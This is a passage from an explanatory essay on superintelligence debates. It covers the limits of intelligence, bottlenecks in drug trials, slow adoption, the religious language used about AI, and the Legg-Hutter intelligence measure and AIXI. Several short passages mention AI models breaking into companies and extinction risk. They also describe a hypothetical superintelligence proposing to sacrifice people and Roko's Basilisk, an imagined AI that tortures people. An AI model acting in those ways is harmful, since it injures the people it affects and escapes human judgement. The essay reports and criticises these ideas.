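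Some hold those premises more strongly than others. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon as expecting systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight", while Amodei says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". If Amodei is right that intelligence has limits, those limits apply to hostile machines as well as helpful ones.

### What no amount of intelligence can do

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit. The last column of the table gives some of what would still be possible within each.

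| Limit | What it rules out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light; computing for less than a minimum energy per erased bit | Great savings, since today's chips use far more than the minimum |
| Real time | Skipping an experiment that no simulation can replace | Better simulations; many experiments at once |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, or arranging matter in any way at all | Better designs and faster factories |
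| Ignorance, observability and control | Perfect prediction from imperfect measurements | Better instruments |
| Computational complexity | Fast, exact answers to every hard problem | Approximate answers, which are often good enough |
| Logic | A proof of every truth, or a general test for whether a program will ever stop | Answers to a great many particular questions |

Limits on what can be measured restrict prediction more than it may seem. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, because the smaller error would grow back to its original size in about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Even a superintelligence that excelled at meteorology could therefore be unable to predict whether it will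 rain on a given afternoon next year.

These limits don't settle much about the actual predictions, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The table doesn't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800. The limits rule out an all-powerful superintelligence, but Amodei's forecast doesn't require one. His list of limits also includes constraints that come from people, which theirs leaves out, and these may matter more than the speed of light for most of his predictions.

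### A drug, with the thinking done a hundred times faster

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in AI research applies to medicine too. Suppose a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes about 11 days instead of three years, but the trials still take seven years.

| Case | Thinking | Trials | Total | Complete rounds in ten years |
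| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 11 days | 7 years | About 7 years | 1 |
| Trials cut to one year as well | 11 days | 1 year | About 1 year | 9 |

Thinking a million times faster would barely improve on the second row. A company could test many more drugs at once, which would help a great deal, but it still couldn't use the results of one round to design the next round within the decade.

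Amodei replies that better intelligence would change the trials too, because much of their length comes from having to test drugs that barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, a simple trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, while one that works five times as well needs only 64. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish, and cites the Covid vaccines that regulators approved in nine months.

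But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years, a trial with 64 patients takes as long as one with 1,600. Safety testing also requires many patients. To be 95 per cent confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. The Covid trials went quickly partly because the disease was so widespread that enough volunteers in the comparison group soon fell ill.

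Ageing is the hardest case, since its effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a biological marker that shows early whether a treatment is working, but says it must be one that researchers can't improve without improving health. Such markers have proved unreliable before. In 2021 the US regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although only one of its two main trials found that it helped patients.

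Amodei's reply is therefore convincing for infections and some cancers, where a strong drug shows its effect within months, but much less so for preventing disease and extending life. The tenfold acceleration he predicts depends at least as much on faster trials as on faster thinking, and faster trials depend on biology and regulators as well as on AI.

### How quickly would anyone use it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even working inventions would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the making of useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor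 expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can be very important. They count electricity as one, and it eventually changed nearly everything. Genewein and colleagues, however, describe Narayanan and Kapoor's view as one in which AI matters no more than the internet or smartphones.

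Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that fears and hopes about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. They say people already get most of their abilities from tools and institutions, and will have AI tools as well. They doubt that a machine could do much better than well-equipped people at predicting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are more concerned with how much control people hand over to AI.

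The evidence of 2026 is mixed. AI's proofs in mathematics came much faster than gradual change would suggest, but proofs, unlike medical advances, don't depend on institutions adopting them. Naam found that staff at AI companies, which have fewer obstacles to adoption than almost anyone, still use AI for much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Amodei has a fair answer for his own field, though. Drugs are slow to develop, but doctors generally use an effective one once regulators have approved it.

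Slow adoption is also a stronger reason to doubt predictions of utopia than predictions of catastrophe. Regulators, doctors and patients can each delay a cure, but a computer attack needs nobody's permission. The models that broke into real companies did not need those companies to adopt them first. Newport, who has doubts about superintelligence, also thinks that agents built on language models could do enormous harm without it.

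### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that this disagreement is mainly a philosophical dispute about the past and future of technology, and less a technical one about AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society for good or ill, and a more varied group of "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can make predictions, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run.

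Their best historical example is the American historian Henry Adams, who used the same method as Kurzweil, with coal instead of microchips. Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and in 1904 he proposed a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini think that those who call a transformation inevitable carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that it will happen, not only that it might. Belief in inevitability also helps cause a race, since anyone who thinks superintelligence is certain has a reason to build it first. This closely matches Marks's account of why developers carry on. Technical knowledge doesn't settle such questions, and Fisher and Severini want historians and philosophers to count as experts too. They quote Hinton's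 remark that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

Their study dates from January 2025, and some of the dispute has since become easier to test. METR can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and interpreting the result doesn't require a theory of history. But METR's data can't show how fast hospitals and governments will change, and both camps still argue about that from cases such as electricity and the internet.

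### Would it be worth the risk?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, challenges the assumption that superintelligence would be valuable enough to justify great dangers. It argues against the 2024 proposal by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to build data centres at full speed despite the climate damage, in the hope that AI will later repair it.

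The chapter presents a dilemma. A machine with every possible kind of intelligence might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computation that it would solve a problem like climate change too late. A more limited machine is easier to imagine, but its makers would have to choose which abilities to give it and might leave out some that the problem requires.

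Climate change and poverty also persist partly because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone involved, and there may not be one. This is a serious objection to talk of "fixing the climate", but less so to talk of curing cancer, which nearly everyone wants. Technology can also make agreement less necessary. If clean power becomes the cheapest kind, people will buy it out of self-interest.

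Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the chapter adds that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. On this view, a machine that finds what people have missed must be free to set its own goals, and that same freedom would let it choose bad ones. AlphaFold is a counterexample, at least in the narrow field of protein structure prediction, since it became superhuman without choosing any goals.

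The chapter concludes that the risk is "simply unacceptable", because the odds of failing to build a useful superintelligence are much greater than the odds of success. The evidence doesn't support that estimate, since a lack of proof that superintelligence would solve these problems makes success uncertain, not improbable. The chapter also says there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity, a claim that is harder to maintain after the mathematics of 2026. Its case against knowingly worsening the climate is much stronger, because it weighs certain damage against an uncertain reward.

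Those who want to hurry also make a moral argument, that people are dying now of diseases a superintelligence might cure. A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about 8.3 billion, or roughly 0.7 per cent. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean losing 0.7 per cent of humanity. If a year of extra safety work lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, waiting would save more lives than it lost. If the risk is 10 per cent, which is Hubinger's lower bound, the work would have to remove only about a fourteenth of it.

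This calculation counts only people alive today and treats every death alike. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait. There is no reason to wait for someone who puts the total risk below 0.7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a delay would improve safety. If a careful company stopped while a careless one carried on, the year would be lost and the danger might grow. Many developers give this as their reason for not stopping.

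## Why is superintelligence described in religious terms, and what does that prove?

Endless life, a final catastrophe and a mind far above the human one were religious subjects long before they were technical ones, so people who expect them from AI often borrow religious words. A few believers mean these words literally, but many more use them as figures of speech. Critics use the same words as an accusation. Some of the best-known remarks about building a god are second-hand, reported by people who had quarrelled with the supposed speaker.

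### A church with hardly any worshippers

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, came closest to using religious language about AI literally. In 2015 he registered a religious non-profit in California called Way of the Future. Its mission was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) reports that the church's tax records up to 2017 show no activities, assets, revenue or expenses. Levandowski drafted its bylaws in May 2017, the day after Uber threatened to fire him for refusing to cooperate in a lawsuit over files from Google, his former employer.

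Levandowski then told WIRED that the coming machine would "effectively be a god", though not the kind that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. If something was a billion times smarter than the smartest human, he asked, what else would anyone call it? In this sense, "god" means something vastly more intelligent than humans, and a person could accept the label without worshipping anything. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its $175,172 to a civil rights fund. When he revived it in late 2023, he spoke of AI systems that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church*. He claimed a congregation of a couple of thousand people, but the only one Valentino could find was a Reddit group with 342 members, which may have nothing to do with him. The church is therefore poor evidence that many people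 practised an AI religion.

Most other literal uses of religious language come from small groups. The Spectator Australia reported that the creed of the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, includes the lines "Death is optional" and "God is technological".

### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky was 17 when he gave superintelligence a place that religions usually give to God. In November 1996 he announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, advertised that it included the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. Two weeks later, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", another member asked how he could be so sure. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied with an argument:

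1. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. The chain usually ends in a goal that evolution or upbringing put there, which has no justification of its own.
3. A real meaning of life would have to justify itself, much as a First Cause would have to exist without a cause. It would therefore be the same for every mind.
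4. He had not managed to find it, but minds far beyond the human level might.
5. Until they do, the sensible goal is to create them.

He concluded that the superintelligent "Powers" would be ethical, because they would know of any objective meaning in human lives. If lives had none, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He admitted that his belief in such a meaning was partly faith, then asked his critic whether the statement was now "sufficiently atheist".

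The argument is structured like a classic proof of God and has the same main gap, since nothing in it shows that a self-justifying goal exists. But its steps are open to refutation, and Yudkowsky himself later gave up the conclusion. He went from wanting superintelligence as fast as possible to wanting governments to forbid it. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now starts from the opposite premise. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) lists among the institute's central beliefs that a mind can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.

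Yudkowsky's account of discovering the subject reads like a conversion. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls opening a library copy of a Vinge story, reading one sentence about the singularity and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Yet his *The Singularitarian Principles* defined "Singularitarian" broadly enough to include people who were merely curious, or who thought the singularity better than the alternatives but nothing "to sing hosannas about". When Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* whether he was religious in any way, he said no, and added that humanity should say "Oops" about religion and move on.

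### Musk, Page and the "digital god"

The story that Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to build a god comes from Elon Musk. In a 2023 television interview, Musk recalled that Page had wanted superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. The words "if you will" mark the phrase as Musk's own. But a Twitter post reproduced by Futurism (2023) put "Digital God" in quotation marks, as though Page had said it.

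Musk gave more detail under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that Page had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk also said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived.

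Musk had a motive to tell it this way, because his case depended on having founded OpenAI for the good of humanity. Another witness, the physicist Max Tegmark, also wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page called Musk a speciesist. In Tegmark's version, however, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good. (Tegmark wasn't neutral either, since Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark co-founded.) The insult is therefore fairly well supported, but only Musk reports the remark about extinction.

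Musk uses religious terms loosely. In December 2026 he applied the word "gods" to engineers, saying that for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, "we are the gods", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026).

People seem to express fear of AI more strongly in private than in public, whereas public talk of gods is usually stronger than any belief that anyone has documented. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, wrote a post describing executives who choose sensible phrases for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. When Coxon resigned, some people called the warning a publicity stunt, and Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, took this as a measure of how little the public trusts the industry.

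### Welcoming a successor

Some researchers avoid religious language but accept the idea that usually alarms people most, that AI will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The most eminent is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons for arguing that this succession is inevitable. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no agreed plan for running the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

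The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest, since the cleverest people hold rather little power. Still, the argument doesn't depend on faith, and its premises are close to those of Yudkowsky and Soares. They disagree about whether it matters who inherits the world. Sutton thinks people could be proud of AI as parents are proud of their children, an idea the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

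Sutton also does not welcome just any successor. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical review, calls him a "successionist" but acknowledges his repeated point that futures run by AI can be good or bad and that people should choose deliberately between them. Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*, interviewed him for a series about what would make a "worthy successor", a question that assumes some successors would be unworthy. Sutton has made such statements directly and in public, so he is much better evidence for this view than Page.

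### Old stories in new machines

Scholars linked technology to religion well before the current AI boom. According to a summary quoted in The New Atlantis, the historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced the faith in invention to a strain of Christianity that saw technology as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall. Francis Bacon expressed a very similar view in 1620, writing that people had lost both their innocence and their command over nature in the Fall, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. Noble followed the idea from medieval monasteries to nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI, and complained that engineers in search of transcendence neglect ordinary human needs.

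Noble's history helps explain where the vocabulary came from. It also shows that a religious motive proves little about results, because the experimental science Bacon promoted worked extremely well.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, and found the same four linked elements in both. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) reads these two writers and their successors as promising that technology will free the mind from a body "bound-to-death". Geraci's pattern also fits *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky kept revising after 1996.

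| Element | Ancient apocalypses | *Staring into the Singularity* | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dualism | Good and evil powers divide the world | Human minds on one side, "Powers" beyond human understanding on the other | Partly: human minds are limited, not wicked |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer under a corrupt order | "I have had it with this planet", after a list that includes disease, dictatorship and hunger | Well |
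| A transcendent new world | God replaces the present world with a perfect one | Life after the singularity, so different that it is futile to discuss it | Well, but people have to bring it about |
| Purified bodies | The dead rise in bodies that don't decay | Minds enhanced beyond human limits and free from death | Well |

The pattern fits some writers better than others. It fits Amodei's hopeful essay badly, because he predicts longer lives in ordinary bodies and discusses at length what would slow progress down. But it also fits some projects that nobody would call religious. The campaign against smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared successful in 1980, had a clear enemy, a suffering world, the promise of a future permanently free of the disease, and healthier bodies for everyone.

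Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, draws the religious comparison more broadly in his book *Tech Agnostic*. In a passage published in Nautilus, he lists AI gods, an AI Jesus, robot priests, the singularity as a kind of "rapture", and marketing messages based on religious thinking. A category this broad would also include much ordinary advertising, such as that for cars and perfume.

Another explanation is that AI fills a gap that religion left. Jeremy Nixon co-founded A.G.I. House, a San Francisco residence whose earliest gatherings attracted many of the founders and important researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), he told the New York Times that he had met a generation of scientists who grew up on books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and turned to technology instead of religion. Nixon is well placed to notice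 this pattern, but the claim rests on his impression of the people he met.

The science journalist Adam Becker focuses more on whether the promises are true than on sociology. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes a belief in salvation through technology. This belief reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the industry's pursuit of profit and promises escape from all limits, including death. Becker spends much of the book arguing that physics and biology stand in the way of these promises. In a review titled *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) compares the believers to the alchemists who promised the emperor Rudolf II eternal youth and riches and wasted his money.

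The comparison with alchemy makes it easy to forget that physicists have since made gold. In 1980 a team in California used a particle accelerator to turn tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, at a cost far greater than the gold was worth. The alchemists' goal was possible but their method could not work, and only chemistry and physics could show this. Likewise, Becker's arguments from physics would count against superintelligence even if its supporters were not at all religious.

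### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offer a different family tree. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to AGI:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to go beyond natural human limits.
- **Extropianism:** an optimistic form of transhumanism from around 1990, opposed to limits on life and growth.
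- **Singularitarianism:** the singularity is coming, and people should help it go well.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form: minds should merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism:** the far future should weigh heavily, perhaps above all else, in moral decisions.

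Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to eugenics. The first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of their leaders, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Later transhumanists wanted to improve people through genetic and other technologies instead, and the remaining movements grew up around them, sharing many members, forums and donors. Gebru and Torres argue that the habit of ranking people by intelligence survived and now shapes the goal of AGI. According to The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), they also don't regard aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers as a safeguard.

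The link through Huxley is documented. The claim of descent is less convincing for effective altruism, whose early members focused mostly on poverty and cheap ways to prevent malaria. Good's argument has no premise about breeding or heredity. The bundle also includes both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want a treaty against it. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that the two groups share a view of what AI could do, but then knowing that someone belongs to the bundle does little to predict what they will support.

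Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres mistakes extreme thought experiments for plans. Most professional ethicists ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, for better and worse. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs, and the article concedes that the danger comes from this. But it finds that Torres has little evidence that anyone has acted on the most extreme ideas.

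The origins of the belief in superintelligence don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton founded eugenics, but he also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is valid regardless of his politics. An idea's origins are still a reason to check whether it inherited a bad assumption. For superintelligence, the obvious one to check is that minds can be ranked on a single scale.

### The charge of idolatry

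Religious critics take the comparison especially seriously because they see a false god as a real danger. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 document on AI from two Vatican departments, describes people who turn to AI for meaning and warns that substituting "an artifact of human making" for God is idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, because those had mouths but couldn't speak. It argues that people who worship AI are ultimately worshipping humanity and become slaves to their own work.

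Pope Leo XIV has continued the warnings, which people at the centre of the industry dismissed, according to the New York Times report that New Savanna quotes. But he doesn't consider ambitious technology sinful in itself. In a November 2025 message to AI developers, he wrote that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", a cautious version of the belief whose history Noble wrote.

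The charge of idolatry is about how people treat a machine, whatever the machine can do. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the religion blogger religionprof (2026) worries less about conscious machines rebelling than about people who "treat the work of their hands as divine". A real superintelligence would make people more tempted to do this.

*ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) describes how people might come to treat a superintelligence as a god without any church. Nobody checks a pocket calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, and Uyar thinks people would come to trust a superintelligence in the same way on every subject. He imagines a machine that has already wiped out several diseases and now proposes sacrificing a small group of people to stop a pandemic. Many would accept its judgement because of its record. But people learned to trust calculators on sums they could check,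 and nobody could check this decision in the same way. The evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues raise for AI research is therefore a political problem too.

### Does the resemblance make the belief false?

In the talk where he credits Bostrom's argument with persuading Silicon Valley, Cegłowski also distinguishes between judging an idea by its reasoning (the inside view) and judging it by who holds it and how they behave (the outside view). His example, which (Roughly) Daily reprints, is a group who can prove to anyone in an hour that a UFO is on its way. Their case has no visible flaw, but they wear robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so a sensible visitor concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski finds that the fear of superintelligence looks much the same from the outside. He calls it "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse", with immortality and a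 God that believers build themselves, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts.

MIRI grants that most people who have expected the world to be transformed soon were wrong, and that strange behaviour is some evidence against an idea. It replies that an objection is useful only if it works better against false claims than against true ones. Many deluded people thought they could fly before the Wright brothers, but that history was a poor guide to whether an aeroplane would work. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

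A little probability makes the point more precise. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(religious language if superintelligence is coming) / P(religious language if it isn't)

People would probably use religious language about a superhuman machine whether it was real, as Levandowski's question to WIRED suggests, or imaginary. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance, and puts the probability of such language at 0.8 if superintelligence is real and 0.9 if it is imaginary. Hearing the language changes the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8/0.9, or about 0.22, so the chance falls from 20 to 18 per cent. They could learn much from it only if they thought a real superintelligence would inspire hardly any such talk.

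The outside view still has some force for people who can't judge the arguments, which on this subject is nearly everyone. MIRI replies that a good argument outweighs appearances, but Cegłowski's imaginary cultists had arguments that seemed good too. The solution is to find something to measure. Cegłowski opens the same talk with an example. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, a fear as apocalyptic as any in this section. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the physics fairly well.

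No known laws of intelligence allow such a calculation. In 2017 MIRI itself called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". That problem is smaller now that METR can measure how much AI speeds up research at one company.

David Chalmers's 2010 paper “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis” shows how far the argument for superintelligence can go without faith. His first premise is that there will be human-level AI, and he gives two arguments for it. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy how it works. Evolution also produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers who can plan should be able to produce it too. He then assumes that people will build the first AI by a method they can keep improving, which would let them build a machine cleverer than any person. Writing software is such a method, unlike having children.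 By Good's reasoning, that machine could design a cleverer one, which could do the same in turn. Chalmers also argues that an intelligence explosion could occur without a single measurable "general intelligence".

Each step can be wrong, and Thorstad's objections to the last one are serious. But no step involves a promise of salvation or requires trust in a prophet. A religious person may have the best reason to reject the copying argument, since Cegłowski points out that a devout listener might think a brain impossible without a soul. Later in the paper, Chalmers discusses whether a future machine could rebuild dead people from brain scans, recordings and writings, which sounds a lot like resurrection, but the main argument doesn't depend on that discussion.

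### What the comparison can reveal

The comparison with religion works better as a test of how people hold a belief, and the test is easiest to apply to predictions with dates. In 1844 the followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October. When nothing happened, some decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven. Vinge took more of a risk when he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, because anyone will be able to see whether it has arrived by then. A forecast of "a few thousand days" is much safer to make. AI forecasters have missed many dates, but a missed date alone isn't a sign of faith. It matters more whether the forecaster then becomes less confident or decides that the singularity has already arrived in some less visible form.

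Deference is harder to measure. Much of what the public hears about superintelligence consists of probabilities from a few well-known people, which a listener can only accept or reject. Amodei has complained about colleagues who talk like prophets, though people take his own forecasts seriously mainly because of who he is. The oddest case is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's website LessWrong about a future AI that tortures everyone who knew it was possible and didn't help to build it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls this "AI hell" and recounts how Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. The ban doesn't prove that he believed the story, but banning discussion is a bad habit in a community devoted to reasoning. On the other hand, these people constantly contradict one another in public, and Anthropic let outside evaluators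 check how fast its research was going.

The most worrying resemblance to religion is the idea of a single good that outweighs all others. Yudkowsky's Interim Meaning was one, since it turned everything else into a means of reaching the singularity. Longtermist arithmetic can have the same effect. If a good outcome from AI would lead to 10^16 future lives, then raising its chance by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives on paper, and almost any sacrifice today looks small by comparison. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any loss on earth, and it has the same flaw, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can check. Schmidt's proposal to build data centres at full speed and let AI repair the climate later has the same structure, though it doesn't mention religion.

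## Is intelligence one quantity that a machine could have far more of?

Calling a machine "far more intelligent than people" assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that minds can have more or less of. Gebru and Torres trace that assumption to eugenics, but the strongest case for it is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind, and the formula has nothing to do with ranking people.

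### One number for every possible mind

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Almost any game, puzzle or job can fit this pattern. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

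The score adds up an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
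- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

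Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's scale. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude program that only remembered which actions had been rewarded would score higher. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Nobody knows where "human level" would fall on the scale.

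### The agent at the end of the scale

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. It works like this:

1. List every environment that a computer could simulate, and give each a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of complexity.
2. After each observation, raise the probability of the environments that predicted it and lower the rest.
3. For every possible plan, work out the reward it would bring in each environment, and average these rewards using the probabilities.
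4. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and return to step 2.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment that is likely to bring more reward later already raises a plan's expected reward. It has the best weighted average across environments because its starting beliefs use the same weights as the score, but it doesn't get the best result in every environment.

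Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and treat it as the endpoint of a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence as earlier regions. If they are right, "more intelligent" has a definite meaning at every level up to that limit, and the human level is not a natural stopping point. They add that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with the method that trains a language model, not with the trained model.

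They also suggest that a model learning to predict huge amounts of text does something like step 2, and that search and planning could supply the other steps. This gives some theoretical reason to think that current methods could produce much more capable systems, although Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete.

### Three weaknesses in the theory

No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score or build AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that even a program that could revise its answer forever would not be sure to settle on AIXI's choice, although such a program could settle on the choice of an agent that is nearly as good. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is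 random. That is a fair defence of a definition, but it wouldn't help an inspector enforce OpenAI's proposed ceiling on superintelligence.

AIXI also can't model itself. Its list of possible environments contains only those a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. It therefore has no hypothesis in which it is part of the world, or in which it meets another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

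Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI. Each copy gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that models itself as separate from the world betrays its copy, while one that models itself as part of the world expects its copy to make the same choice, and so cooperates. The extension largely repairs the theory, although its agents are still idealised.

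The weights are a more serious problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a task that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. Suppose there are only three tasks, and two languages give them opposite weights.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
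| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

With the first set of weights, X gets 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525 and narrowly beats Y. Y wins easily when the weights are reversed, even though neither agent has changed.

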